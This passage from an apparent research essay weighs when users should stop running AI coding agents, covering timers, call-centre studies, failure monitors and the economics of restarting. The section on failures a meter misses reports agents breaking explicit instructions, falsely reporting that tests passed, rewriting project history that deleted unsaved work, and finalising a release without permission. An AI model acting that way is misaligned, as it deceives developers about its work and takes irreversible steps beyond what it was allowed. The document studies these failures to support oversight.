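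A list of completed steps shows what the agent has done, which helps a user judge what is worth keeping. If the agent began with a plan, the list may also show that five of six steps are finished. But the sixth may take longer than the other five together, and the agent may add a seventh. The trace takes the most effort to read, but it can show why the agent is doing something, so it offers the best chance of catching a wrong assumption early.

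Timers affect how a wait feels as well as what the user knows. Tan and Nov (2026), in *Counting the Wait*, gave 425 people two sets of visual puzzles with a forced wait of 10, 30 or 60 seconds in between. Each person saw either the seconds elapsed, the seconds remaining or no timer. People with a countdown reported more frustration than those with an elapsed-time display (30.7 against 24.1 out of 100). The wait felt longest without a timer, though the difference was clear only when compared with the countdown. None of this affected how well people did on the second set of puzzles.

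The experiment measured feelings and accuracy but not abandonment, and participants had no button for ending the wait. Tan and Nov excluded 165 of the 600 people they recruited for answering fewer than 80 per cent of the questions. Many of those may have run out of time, but the group could also include people who lost interest during the wait. For waits of unpredictable length, Tan and Nov advise against precise countdowns and suggest an elapsed-time clock or a message that the system is still working.

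### When a long wait predicts a longer one

Although a clock doesn't show the remaining time, it can help a user estimate it. Suppose that the share of runs still going after t minutes is

(2/(t + 2))².

Half of these runs finish within 50 seconds, but a few last much longer. A run that has already lasted t minutes will last another t + 2 minutes on average.

| Minutes waited | Runs still going | Average minutes remaining | Chance of finishing in the next minute |
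|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2 | 56% |
| 2 | 25% | 4 | 36% |
| 8 | 4% | 10 | 17% |
| 18 | 1% | 20 | 9% |

The average remaining time grows because the short runs drop out, as they do among Copilot's turns.

Suppose that a finished result is worth $10 and that watching costs the user $1 a minute. A user who can stop at any time only has to decide whether the next minute is worth it. After eight minutes, the agent has a 17 per cent chance of finishing in the next minute, which is worth $1.74, more than the minute costs. The user should keep watching until about the eighteenth minute, when the chance has fallen to 9 per cent. Someone who had to commit to watching until the end would gain nothing by continuing after eight minutes, because the expected remaining wait would cost $10. This reason for stopping does not apply to someone who is busy with other work while the agent runs.

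Elapsed time means something different when run times are more regular. If a set of tests always takes between 10 and 12 minutes, a user who has waited nine minutes should wait for them to finish.

In *The effects of acute stress on the calibration of persistence*, Lempert, McGuire and colleagues (2017) tested whether people can tell these situations apart. Participants watched a token that was worth nothing until it matured, when they could sell it for 10 cents. They could give up at any time and move on to a new token. A bar on the screen showed how long they had waited, but not how long was left. For half of the 120 participants, the delays were spread evenly between 0 and 20 seconds. For the rest, most tokens matured quickly but some took more than 40 seconds.

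The best time to give up is the one that earns the most per second. If F is the share of tokens that mature before time t, and τ is the average wait for those tokens, giving up at t earns

10·F / (F·τ + (1 − F)·t + 2)

cents per second, where the 2 is the gap in seconds between tokens. With evenly spread delays, giving up after 10 seconds earns 0.53 cents per second and always waiting earns 0.83, so people should never quit. With the heavy-tailed delays, they should quit after 2.22 seconds.

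An earlier set of experiments, *Decision makers calibrate behavioral persistence on the basis of time-interval experience* (2012), showed that people adjust how long they wait based on the delays they experience, though imperfectly. In the group that should have quit after 2.22 seconds, only 5 of 60 people had an average limit below that. Most waited too long rather than quitting impatiently.

Lempert and colleagues measured actual quitting, but their participants saw many similar tokens in a few minutes, whereas an agent's tasks vary. Participants could also gain by quitting because the next token might mature immediately. A user who stops an agent and restarts it on the same difficult task may face another run that is just as slow.

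### Callers who hang up

Call-centre records offer better evidence on how people behave when they expect a wait of a certain length. Webb, Yu and Bretthauer (2020) found in *Linking Delay Announcements, Abandonment, and Service Time* that each minute beyond the announced wait raised the rate at which callers hung up by as much as 52 per cent. If that increase compounds, callers three minutes past the announced time hang up at up to 3.5 times the earlier rate.

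People seem to compare a wait with what they expected even if nobody gives them an estimate. In *The Reference Effect of Delay Announcements*, Yu, Allon and Bassamboo (2021) studied two call centres of an Israeli bank, partly through a field experiment, and inferred callers' expectations with a statistical model. In waits of 90 seconds or more, callers were loss-averse about time, with or without announcements. A minute longer than expected bothered them more than a minute shorter pleased them. People who use AI agents presumably form expectations too, from how long similar requests took.

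The effect of the announcements themselves is less certain. *Impact of Delay Announcements in Call Centers* found that hang-ups varied with the messages callers heard. But when Bassamboo, Allon and Yu (2017) looked for an effect in data from a medium-sized call centre, their first analysis was ambiguous. Part of the difficulty may be that an announcement can make some callers leave as soon as they hear the estimate and others leave later, particularly if the wait exceeds it. *Call Centers with Delay Information* (2011) separates these two kinds of hang-up in a mathematical model.

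An estimate for an agent run could likewise lead some users to cancel at once and others to stop the run when it took longer than estimated. In the heavy-tailed example above, the average run takes two minutes. If the screen showed "about two minutes", a quarter of the runs would take longer, and those would last another four minutes on average, though many of them could be sound. "Usually under five minutes" would be vaguer, but fewer than one run in ten would take longer.

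All the call-centre field studies measured abandonment, which makes them more relevant to stopping than satisfaction surveys. But a caller who hangs up usually loses their place in the queue, whereas an agent user can walk away and let the run continue. Some of the impatience that makes callers hang up would therefore make agent users leave without stopping the run.

### Visible effort and perceived quality

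Waiting can also make people rate the result more highly. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use a chatbot that began its answers after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, with the same model writing all the answers. On a seven-point scale, people rated the answers as more thoughtful after 9 or 20 seconds (about 6.1) than after 2 (5.8). They also rated the answers as slightly more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31 per cent took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, while 14 per cent suspected a technical problem.

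The longer delays didn't significantly change how many prompts people sent. They couldn't have changed how many answers people stopped, because Tan and colleagues disabled the controls while the chatbot was responding. People sometimes prefer faster replies. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 31 of 54 participants preferred the virtual agent that replied after 1.5 seconds, and 33 disliked the one that took 6.5. If speed had made no difference, about 18 would have chosen each. People may take a pause as a sign of careful thought in a text chat but find it awkward in a conversation with a virtual agent.

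Showing people the work has a similar effect to making them wait for it. Pu and colleagues cite Ryan Buell and Michael Norton's 2011 research on the "labor illusion", in which visible signs of computation can make a result seem better whatever its quality. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with a chatbot that gave advice on personal problems. Some participants saw a short statement of the chatbot's "thinking" for five seconds before each reply. Participants who saw no such statement described the chatbot as less warm and felt it had made little effort, although the instructions for generating the advice were the same.

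Showing people a longer version of an AI's reasoning doesn't necessarily have a larger effect than showing them a brief one. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants made decisions with an AI's help after learning that it lacked an important piece of information. They agreed with the AI 77.3 per cent of the time without seeing its reasoning, 81.3 per cent with a brief version and 81.7 per cent with a long one.

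These experiments measured satisfaction, perceived quality or agreement, not stopping. If visible effort makes users expect a better result, it could lead them to wait longer for an agent, even when the run is failing.

### Apparent dithering

More detail can also make an agent look worse. A list of steps shows that the agent has opened the same file four times, which a spinner would hide, and the user may conclude that the agent is dithering. Repetition is more common in expensive runs, but rereading a file after changing it can be sensible. Too little detail can make useful work look like dithering too, as when Codex reads silently for ten minutes before it writes any code.

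The display also affects whether users stay to judge the agent's work. In the Sidecar test, people without the side chat switched away much more when making videos than when building applications. While making videos, they saw little except a spinner and the finished clip, whereas the coding agent showed them a trace and the code as it grew. A more detailed display could therefore keep users at the screen and then give them more reasons to press stop.

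People also complain when ordinary chatbots think for a long time. According to TechRadar's *You can now toggle GPT-5's thinking time for faster or smarter answers*, OpenAI added a control over thinking time after users said GPT-5's answers could take longer than they liked. The waits annoyed people, but the extra thinking may still have been useful.

### Asking for an answer now, or paying for speed

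ChatGPT's thinking-time control lets users choose a shorter wait before they send a request. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI offers Plus and Business subscribers Standard and Extended thinking, and Pro subscribers can also choose Light or Heavy. ChatGPT saves the choice, so a user who loses patience once can shorten every later wait without interrupting an answer.

Android Central's *Gemini is rolling out a new button* describes an "Answer now" button in Google's Gemini that cuts the reasoning short and gets a reply from the same model. An older button, "Skip", switched to a faster model. Digital Watch's *Gemini introduces Answer Now button for faster AI replies* adds that the new button appears next to the spinning status indicator, and that Google intends it for general questions where speed matters more than detailed analysis.

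Pressing this button would be clearer evidence of impatience than pressing Escape, because the user still wants an answer to the same question, only sooner.

An equivalent button would be harder to build for a coding agent. A chatbot can write a shorter answer from the reasoning it has done so far, but a coding agent may have changed only three of six files that need to change together. It would have to finish or undo those edits first, and it couldn't report the result of a test that was still running.

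Paying for speed avoids that problem because the agent still does all the work. Anthropic's Fast Mode makes only the output 2.5 times as fast, so a ten-minute turn with six minutes of output and four minutes of tests would take 6.4 minutes. The 3.6 minutes saved justify paying up to $3.60 extra if the user is watching and values a minute at $1, but nothing extra if the user has gone to lunch.

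## Whether stops over cost or time catch failing runs

When a person stops an agent, nobody learns how the run would have ended. So researchers let agents finish hundreds of benchmark tasks, test the results, and work out which runs a given rule would have stopped. Most of the evidence on how well cost and time reveal failure comes from such replays. They test automatic rules rather than people, and their agents used models older than today's.

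### Hard tasks and bad attempts

Bai and colleagues gave eight models 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems reported on GitHub. Across models, success rates were consistently lower on problems that took more tokens. Token use on those problems also varied more from run to run.

Among a model's four runs of the same problem, the relationship nearly vanishes, with only the cheapest doing slightly worse than the rest. (The paper's introduction mentions a decline at the highest costs, but its results describe a plateau.)

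A hypothetical example shows how both findings can hold. Suppose an agent attempts an easy task and a hard task 100 times each. It takes about five minutes on the easy task and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and it takes about 20 minutes on the hard one and succeeds 20 per cent of the time. Within each task, slow attempts are no more likely to fail than quick ones. A user who stops every run at ten minutes will end all the attempts at the hard task and almost none at the easy one. Of those 100 stopped hard-task runs, 80 would have failed, because the agent usually fails at that task, but the time limit does not separate the failing attempts from the successful ones.

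The repeated viewing and editing of files in expensive runs has a similar weakness as a warning sign. Bai and colleagues interpret it as redundant searching in costly, unsuccessful runs, but they compared runs by cost rather than by whether they succeeded. Since the expensive runs of a problem succeeded about as often as most of the cheaper ones, the repetition is better evidence of waste than of failure. A user who stops an agent when it reads a file for the fourth time may well save money without catching a failing run.

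The signs that a particular attempt is going badly are in what the agent does. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, had three models attempt tasks in customer service, tool use and medical diagnosis, with 50 runs per task, and kept only tasks that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They then trained simple classifiers on the agent's actions and the responses to them. Given one failed and one successful run of the same task, the best of these classifiers told them apart 77 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the type of task. Difficulty can't explain this, because both runs were of the same task. But the classifiers had two large advantages over a user. They had access to complete runs, including the endings, and they had learned from about 33 other attempts with known outcomes, which someone fixing a bug for the first time doesn't have.

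### A rule that only counts steps

In their "Duration" control, Wang and colleagues judged runs only by the number of steps taken. This is the closest approximation to a user who considers only how long a run has taken. They applied the control to 500 runs per agent, with five attempts at each of 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified.

The control needs a threshold, and Wang and colleagues chose it by its false-positive rate, the share of successful runs that the rule wrongly stops. Their strictest setting allows a rate of 5 per cent and their loosest 25 per cent. The table converts their percentages into numbers of runs for two of Alibaba's open models and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The last column shows the expected number of failing runs caught if the same number of runs were stopped at random.

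| Model | Setting | Runs stopped | Would have failed | Would have succeeded | Failing runs caught at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Strict | 102 | 90 | 12 | 53 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Loose | 208 | 148 | 60 | 108 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Strict | 49 | 33 | 16 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Loose | 164 | 85 | 79 | 55 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Strict | 45 | 29 | 16 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Loose | 130 | 53 | 77 | 42 |

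With Qwen3.6-27B, the strict setting stopped 49 runs, of which 33 would have failed and 16 would have succeeded. Its precision, the share of stopped runs that would have failed, was 67 per cent. That is twice the precision of stopping runs at random, since a third of this agent's runs failed. Its recall, the share of failing runs that it stopped, was only 20 per cent, and the other 134 failing runs continued to the end.

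The loose setting raised recall to 51 per cent, but 79 of the 164 runs it stopped would have succeeded.

The results for Gemini 3 Flash were worse. At the loose setting, precision was 40.8 per cent, while 32.6 per cent of all runs failed. The rule stopped 130 runs and caught 11 more failures than random stopping would have caught. Length helped to predict failure almost only among the very longest runs. Moving from the strict to the loose setting added 85 stops, of which only 24, or 28 per cent, were of failing runs. Among the runs that the strict setting had left alone, 29 per cent were failing, so stopping a moderately long run was no better than stopping one of these at random. For Qwen3.6-27B, 45 per cent of the added stops were of failing runs, compared with 30 per cent of the runs that the strict setting had left alone, so moderate length still helped to identify failures.

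Even the strict setting saved 11.4 per cent of all tokens with Qwen3.6-27B, as many as 57 average runs would use. It stopped 49 runs, about a tenth of the total, so on average each stopped run would have gone on to use more tokens than an average run uses from start to finish.

The precision of any such rule also depends on how often the agent fails. If b is the share of runs that fail, R the recall and f the false-positive rate, precision is

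b·R / (b·R + (1 − b)·f).

For the strict setting with Qwen3.6-27B, b is 33.4 per cent, R is 19.8 per cent and f is 4.8 per cent, which gives the 67 per cent precision above. If a better agent failed only 10 per cent of the time, with the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would fall to 31 per cent, and more than two-thirds of the stops would end good runs. Stopping long runs can therefore become harmful with a strong agent even if it helped with a weak one and run length still separates failing runs from good ones equally well.

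Almost any stopping rule looks good when the agent usually fails. In *AgentStop*, Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent on a laptop with a small model that solved only 94 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Failed runs took 544 seconds on average and successful ones 275. No run succeeded after step 60, so a limit of 60 steps would not have stopped any run that went on to succeed. But because 81 per cent of the runs failed, even stopping runs at random would have been right about four times out of five.

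### Limits that don't carry over

A user who has learned what a normal run costs with one model may have to relearn it for another. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same problems. The models' order from cheapest to most expensive stayed much the same on the problems that all eight solved and on those that all eight failed, so the differences come mainly from how the models work. For several of the more expensive models, about half of all file views and edits repeated an earlier view or edit of the same file.

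A token limit that suits GPT-5 would therefore stop many sound runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across the eight models, those that used more tokens generally solved more problems. The exception was Kimi-K2, which had the highest cost and the lowest accuracy.

A threshold can also fail when the model stays the same but the tasks change. Liang and colleagues built StopLoss, a monitor that uses an agent's recent steps to estimate how likely it is to fail. They set its threshold using earlier successful runs, aiming to stop no more than 5 per cent of successful runs, and then kept it fixed. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, StopLoss stopped 1.0 per cent of successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, but 27.8 per cent on part of SWE-bench Pro, a costlier set of tasks.

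Liang and colleagues suggest that one reason is the number of checks. StopLoss checks a run at the fifth step and every third step after that, so a longer run gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. Successful runs had a median of 16 steps on Pro and 13 on Verified. The monitor's scores for successful runs may also have shifted. Whatever the cause, the threshold's designers could not have known the real false-positive rate on Pro until they saw how those runs ended.

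Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their thresholds on the same runs they used to report the results, so the false-positive rates were, as expected, close to their targets. They also tried a stricter procedure that used separate runs for the two steps, and got nearly identical results. Users have no comparable way to tune their own rules of thumb.

*Doomed from the Start* gives an idea of how many successful runs a user would need to see to tune a time limit. If a rule wrongly stops 1 per cent of good runs, and runs are independent, the chance that it spares n good runs in a row is 0.99 to the power n, which first falls below 5 per cent when n is 299. So a user who wants to be 95 per cent sure that a personal time limit would stop no more than 1 per cent of good runs would have to see 299 successful runs all finish within it. For a limit that stops no more than 5 per cent,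 the number is 59. A regular user could collect that many in a few weeks, but would need to start over after switching models.

### Rules that read what the agent does

A rule based on the agent's actions should catch failing runs better than a step counter if the signs of failure lie in those actions. FailFast, the main monitor that Wang and colleagues tested, is a small language model that reads the problem description and the agent's last eight steps. They trained it on runs by Qwen3.6-27B, using both the final outcome and partial progress. They measured progress by replaying each run and counting how many of the originally failing tests the unfinished code passed. FailFast ignores the first 20 steps and raises an alarm only after several bad scores.

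AgentStop, the rule that Pham and colleagues designed, uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens it wrote, on the theory that the model's least confident choices are signs of trouble. It also uses the number of tokens in each step and how much each step repeats the previous one. It doesn't interpret the meaning of the text. The original version decides whether to stop the run only once, at a fixed step. Wang and colleagues adapted it to check throughout the run and compared all three rules on the same 500 runs by Qwen3.6-27B.

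| Rule | Strict: failing / good runs stopped | Strict: tokens saved | Loose: failing / good runs stopped | Loose: tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration (step count only) | 33 / 16 | 11.4% | 85 / 79 | 33.7% |
| AgentStop | 35 / 16 | 12.5% | 91 / 83 | 37.2% |
| FailFast | 51 / 16 | 20.4% | 114 / 80 | 49.0% |

At the strict setting, each rule ended 16 good runs, but FailFast caught 18 more failing runs than the step counter, while AgentStop caught only two more than the step counter. With another agent, based on Google's Gemma4-31B, AgentStop and the step counter have identical figures at the two loosest settings. This suggests that AgentStop was relying mostly on run length there, unless someone copied the numbers by mistake.

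FailFast also stops runs sooner. With Qwen3.5-9B at the strict setting, FailFast and the step counter each stopped 90 failing runs and 12 good ones. But FailFast saved 15.7 per cent of the tokens, compared with 10.9 per cent for the step counter, because a rule based on length cannot stop a run until it is already long.

However, FailFast probably recognises hard problems as well as bad attempts. At a false-positive rate of 15 per cent, it caught 58 per cent of failing runs. When Wang and colleagues hid the agent's recent steps and left only the problem description, it still caught 45 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the step counter. The run's length, which FailFast also takes into account, probably helped. When they hid the problem description instead, it caught 49 per cent. The two kinds of information seem to be about equally useful, and they work best together.

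Pham and colleagues reported better results for AgentStop in their own tests. On the laptop coding agent, it could cut the energy wasted on unsuccessful runs by 18 to 19 per cent while losing under 5 per cent of successes. The data included only 94 successes, so that loss is at most four runs and the percentage is imprecise. AgentStop's performance also depends on the model. With an even smaller model that answered questions from the web, it predicted failure no better than chance. Most commercial models don't provide token probabilities in reasoning mode, so AgentStop can't monitor them then.

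### Newer agents and stronger readers

Liang and colleagues used more recent agents, and StopLoss caught much less on SWE-bench Verified than FailFast had. Out of 425 runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, it stopped six of the 119 that would have failed and three of the 306 that would have succeeded. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 it stopped nothing. On the Pro tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, it stopped 30 failing runs and 40 good ones, a precision of 43 per cent when 32 per cent of the runs were failing. (It still lowered the cost per solved task, because the runs it stopped had so much spending ahead of them.)

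Liang and colleagues also tested a step counter, which did no better than chance at telling failing runs from successful ones that had spent similar amounts. Step count and spending rise together, so matching runs on spending removes most of what a step count could reveal. The result therefore doesn't contradict the Duration control results, which came from a different kind of test. Without that matching, failed runs in their data were longer than successful ones for both agents and on both sets of tasks. The content of the recent steps helped a little in the matched comparison. The main version of StopLoss ranked the failing run as riskier 56 to 62 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50.

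The best reader in the study was Claude Opus 5, which received the same short extracts and estimated the probability of failure. Given a failing and a successful run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Verified, it rated the failing one as riskier 75 per cent of the time. A stopping rule based on its estimates stopped 32 failing runs and 14 successful ones, a precision of 70 per cent when only 23 per cent of the runs were failing. Opus's fees exceeded the money saved by stopping runs, but the result shows that a capable reader can find evidence of failure that cost and time readings don't provide. A developer reading the agent's trace is in a similar position, though reading it takes attention.

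Three runs with GPT-5.6 Luna show how these rules can succeed or fail. In one, the agent was still investigating a problem with nested sums in the mathematics library SymPy at step 17. StopLoss gave it a high failure score, and the run later failed. Stopping it at that point would have saved 22.5 of its 30.6 cents. In another SymPy run, the agent reported that its own tests had passed and it was ready to finish. StopLoss let it continue, and the code failed the final check. In the third, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the agent repeatedly tried to recover a terminal that kept echoing its keystrokes. By step 20 it looked hopelessly stuck. StopLoss gave it the highest failure score of the three, and many people would probably have stopped it too, but the agent recovered and solved the problem.

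*Doomed from the Start* looked for earlier evidence of failure inside three small models as they played a crafting game and shopped on a simulated website. It used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. For one model in the crafting game, a probe could tell failing runs from successful ones 86 per cent of the time after the first round. A rule that used only visible behaviour, such as length and error messages, was barely better than chance at that stage and became informative only around the third or fourth round.

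Rules that used the probes saved between 14 and 45 per cent of generated tokens when the target was to spare 95 per cent of good runs, and between 25 and 60 per cent when the target was 90 per cent. The advantage over visible behaviour was largest for one of the shopping agents, where probes saved 42 per cent at the 95 per cent target and behaviour alone saved 10 per cent. In a third, harder environment, which had too few successes to calibrate a rule well, savings fell to 11 per cent for one model and between 1 and 4 per cent for another.

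These tasks were much shorter than most coding jobs, with at most 20 rounds in the crafting game and ten in the shop. Users can't read a model's internal activity, but the providers of closed models can. If the result holds for larger models, providers could warn users about a failing run long before its time or cost looked unusual.

### Agents that judge their own budget

The agent itself would be a simpler source of warnings. *BAGEN* tested this with five models on four kinds of task: a box-pushing puzzle, questions that need a search, coding problems from SWE-bench, and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and space. It recorded each run without a budget limit, then showed the same model the run up to a certain turn and asked it either to estimate how much more budget it would need or to declare the task impossible.

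Every model's estimates were too low more often than too high on every kind of task, and the weaker models were more optimistic than the stronger ones. On runs that eventually failed, the models still judged the task feasible over 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. On the search questions, three of the five models never correctly identified a failing run. An agent's assurance that it is nearly done is therefore a poor reason to keep paying for the run.

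Even so, a rule that ended a run at the model's first "impossible" stopped 550 of 1,094 failing runs. Depending on the model, it cut the tokens used in failing runs by 28 to 64 per cent. These savings are surprisingly large if models recognise failure so late, but they may arise because the rule needs only one "impossible". A model that answers "feasible" on seven turns out of ten will still answer "impossible" early in many runs, and the rule then ends the run even if the model would have changed its answer on the next turn.

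The false-alarm rates in *BAGEN*, from 2.2 to 6.6 per cent, are shares of the checks made on successful runs, whereas the false-positive rates for FailFast are shares of whole runs. Successful runs are also checked repeatedly, so the *BAGEN* rates understate the share of them that would be stopped. Stopping at the first alarm lowered the models' overall success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. For a model that succeeds half the time, that means losing roughly 3 to 8 per cent of its successful runs.

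That would put the better self-assessments in the same range as FailFast's strict setting, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The savings came mostly from the warehouse and coding tasks. They were close to zero on the search questions, because most of those runs ended before the model could stop them.

### Failures that a meter misses

All these rules look for runs that go on too long or get stuck, but an agent can also fail quickly and cheaply. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In 38 per cent of them the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 27 per cent it had misread what the developer wanted. It had misreported its own work in 23 per cent and written faulty code in 18 per cent. (An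 episode can fall into more than one category.)

The study doesn't report how long each error took or what it cost, so it can't show directly how many of them a time or cost limit would miss. But there is little reason to expect errors in several of the categories to be expensive. Editing a file that the user had declared off limits takes no longer than editing any other. In one misreading that Tang and colleagues describe, the user asks for pagination and the agent builds infinite scroll. The time and cost of such a run may look entirely normal.

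Some failures are likely to make a run shorter. In 11 per cent of the episodes, the agent had acted before it knew enough about the project, and this was the most common reason agents misdiagnosed technical problems. An agent that skips reading about the project uses fewer tokens, which may partly explain why the cheapest of four runs did slightly worse than the rest in the data of Bai and colleagues.

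False reports of success are even harder to catch by cost. An agent that says its tests passed when they didn't will end its turn promptly, and a user who watches only the cost will think the run was efficient. StopLoss missed the second SymPy run in much the same way. Between February 2025 and April 2026, errors of all kinds became rarer per user message, but false reports and violations of instructions grew as a share of all errors, while the share from faulty code fell.

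In 90.5 per cent of the episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. Tang and colleagues found just 11 cases of damage that would be hard to reverse. In one, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted work the developer hadn't yet saved to it. In another, an agent finalised a release without permission. Either takes only a few commands, so the damage would be done before a cost counter had moved noticeably. The study counts only errors that developers complained about in the chat, so it misses any they fixed silently or never noticed.

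Security flaws are the clearest example of errors that people may never notice. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic security scanner on the code in their public logs before and after each commit. Vibe-coded work, in which the agent wrote practically everything, introduced about 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote themselves, and about 3.2 times as many as code that people and agents wrote together. Not all of the scanner's warnings are exploitable flaws, but nothing suggests that false warnings could explain a difference this large.

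Vibe coding was also the most expensive style, with a median cost of $2.71 per 100 lines committed, compared with 92 cents when people and agents shared the writing. Higher cost and lower security broadly went together, but this doesn't help a user decide which run to stop, because a single unsafe line adds very little to the cost of a run and the rest of the run may have gone well.

### What people's own stops catch

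People have advantages over the Duration control. A user who thinks a run is taking too long can check what the agent is doing before deciding, like the interviewee who saw the agent searching in the wrong folder. Users also have information that no monitor in these studies had, such as how long their tests usually take, or that a colleague has already fixed the bug. A user who treats a high bill as a reason to look more closely is using a rule more like FailFast than a step counter, and should do better than the step counter's figures suggest. Someone who presses Escape without looking can expect to do about as well as the Duration control at best, and probably worse, because nobody has calibrated how long they wait before stopping a run.

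The public logs allow a rough estimate of how many failing turns people catch by interrupting. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted 4.5 per cent of turns, and that in another 45.7 per cent they let the agent finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. If all these turns and no others went wrong, interruptions caught about 9 per cent of the bad turns. If 17 per cent of the interruptions were over slowness or excess, as in Anthropic's data, those stops caught only about 1.5 per cent of the bad turns.

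These shares would be higher if many of the later objections were changes of mind, and lower if some interruptions ended turns that were going well. They are also shares of turns, so they aren't comparable with the Duration control's recall, which is measured over whole attempts at a task. But unless the assumptions are far off, stops over cost or time catch only a small part of what goes wrong in ordinary use, mainly because people rarely stop an agent for those reasons.

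Recall can be low even if every stop is justified, so this estimate doesn't measure how often users are right to stop a slow or expensive run. The low ratings of some interrupted sessions in the same logs can't establish this either, because the interruption itself lowers the rating.

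## What a stop saves and what it loses

Stopping an agent saves whatever the rest of the run would have cost, and gives up the chance that the run would have succeeded. The user can then drop the task or start again, so there are three options to compare. As before, p is the current run's chance of success, V the value of success and c the remaining cost. Let r be the chance that a fresh run succeeds, and k its full cost. Continuing is the best choice if

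p·V − c > max(0, r·V − k).

The zero is the value of quitting, which should be higher if the user can finish the job by hand using the files the agent has already changed.

In an invented example, success is worth $30, finishing the current run costs another $9, and a fresh run would cost $18 and succeed 67 per cent of the time. Restarting is then worth $20.10 − $18, or $2.10, and quitting is worth nothing. Continuing beats both if p, the current run's chance of success, is above 37 per cent. If the user couldn't restart, the threshold would be 30 per cent.

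Most of these costs may be the user's time. Suppose tokens make up only $1 of the $9 and $2 of the $18, and the user does other work while the agent runs. Restarting is then worth $18.10, and continuing beats it only if p is above 64 per cent. When the user loses little by waiting, the choice depends mainly on which run is more likely to succeed, and quitting rarely makes sense.

### Money already spent

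The rule leaves out what the run has cost so far. Continuing because of past spending is the sunk-cost fallacy, as when a user lets a hopeless run go on because it has already used $11. Impatience leads to the opposite mistake, stopping a run that is worth continuing.

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) lists several explanations researchers have given for why people persist with failing projects. People may persist because of the money already spent, because they feel the project is nearly complete, or because they feel responsible for the decision that started it. The last two could easily apply to an agent user who wrote the prompt and has watched five of six planned steps finish. But the paper reviews research on investments and organisations, not on people using agents.

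A user who cites past spending as a reason to let a run continue may be right, because the work already paid for makes finishing cheaper than starting again. In the example, that work has cut the cost of getting a result from $18 to $9. The money itself is not a reason to continue. Users can check whether they are counting it by asking whether they would pay $9 to finish the run if somebody else had paid for the first half.

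Asking an AI to decide may not remove sunk-cost bias entirely. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave an AI decision model called Jev an investment question that Arkes and Blumer had used in 1985. Jev always declined to invest, but the average probability it assigned to investing rose from 1 per cent to 6 or 7 per cent when the question said that money had already been spent on the project.

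### Waiting for better evidence

The rule above ignores the fact that a user who continues can still stop later. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) analyses a similar choice, in which an agent can keep working or pay to hand the problem over. It points out that continuing has an "option value" because a little more work brings new evidence.

This can matter a great deal. Suppose that the run in the example has a 30 per cent chance of success, so that continuing to the end is worth nothing and restarting looks better. But the agent is about to run a test that costs $1 and will show for certain whether the run is going to succeed. If the result is good, finishing costs another $8 and brings in $30. If it is bad, the user restarts. Waiting for the test is worth

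−1 + 0.3·22 + 0.7·2.10 = $7.07,

more than three times as much as restarting at once. Waiting would be right even if the chance of success were only 6 per cent. Real tests are less conclusive, so the benefit is usually smaller, but a user who is about to give up should first check whether a useful result is due soon.

### Applying the rule to long runs

The Duration control used only the number of steps in each run. Its results provide real values of p, the share of stopped runs that would have succeeded. The table combines the results for Qwen3.6-27B with the invented prices.

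| Runs stopped | Chance of success | Continue | Restart, if 67% succeed | Restart, if 42% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose setting | 48% | $5.40 | $2.10 | −$5.40 |
| Strict setting | 33% | $0.90 | $2.10 | −$5.40 |

If a fresh run succeeds 67 per cent of the time, continuing is best for runs caught by the loose setting, and restarting is best for those caught by the strict one. But 67 per cent is roughly the agent's success rate across all its tasks, which is too high for a task that has already proved hard. The restart experiments below give a lower figure of 42 per cent, though they used a different stopping rule, so it is only a rough guide here. At 42 per cent, restarting is worse than quitting, and continuing is best even for runs caught by the strict setting.

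The assumed cost of finishing matters just as much. On average, the runs stopped at the loose setting would have used about as many more tokens as an average complete run uses in total. If finishing cost $18 instead of $9 for that reason, continuing one of them would be worth −$3.60. If a fresh run had a 42 per cent chance of success, the user should then quit rather than continue or start again.

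### Starting again

Wang and colleagues tested replacing stopped runs with fresh runs by the same model. They did this for the 194 Qwen3.6-27B runs that FailFast had stopped at its loose setting, of which 80 would have succeeded and 114 would have failed.

Restarting the stopped runs from scratch barely changed the overall success rate, which rose from 66.6 to 66.8 per cent. The fresh runs failed in 22 of the 80 cases where the old run would have succeeded, and succeeded in 23 of the 114 where it would have failed, a net gain of one. In all, 81 of the 194 fresh runs (42 per cent) succeeded, and they used about 37 per cent more tokens than finishing the old runs would have. So even with a monitor much better than a step counter, the user would on average have done better to let the stopped runs continue than to restart them.

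The results improved when the new agent could see the old agent's work. In the method that Wang and colleagues call RestartSmart, the new run begins with a clean copy of the project and no record of the earlier conversation. The agent can inspect, apply or remove the old edits. It also gets a note that the edits may be wrong and an instruction to reproduce the bug before trying them. Wang and colleagues chose not to give the agent a written summary because they found that long summaries kept it following the old line of reasoning.

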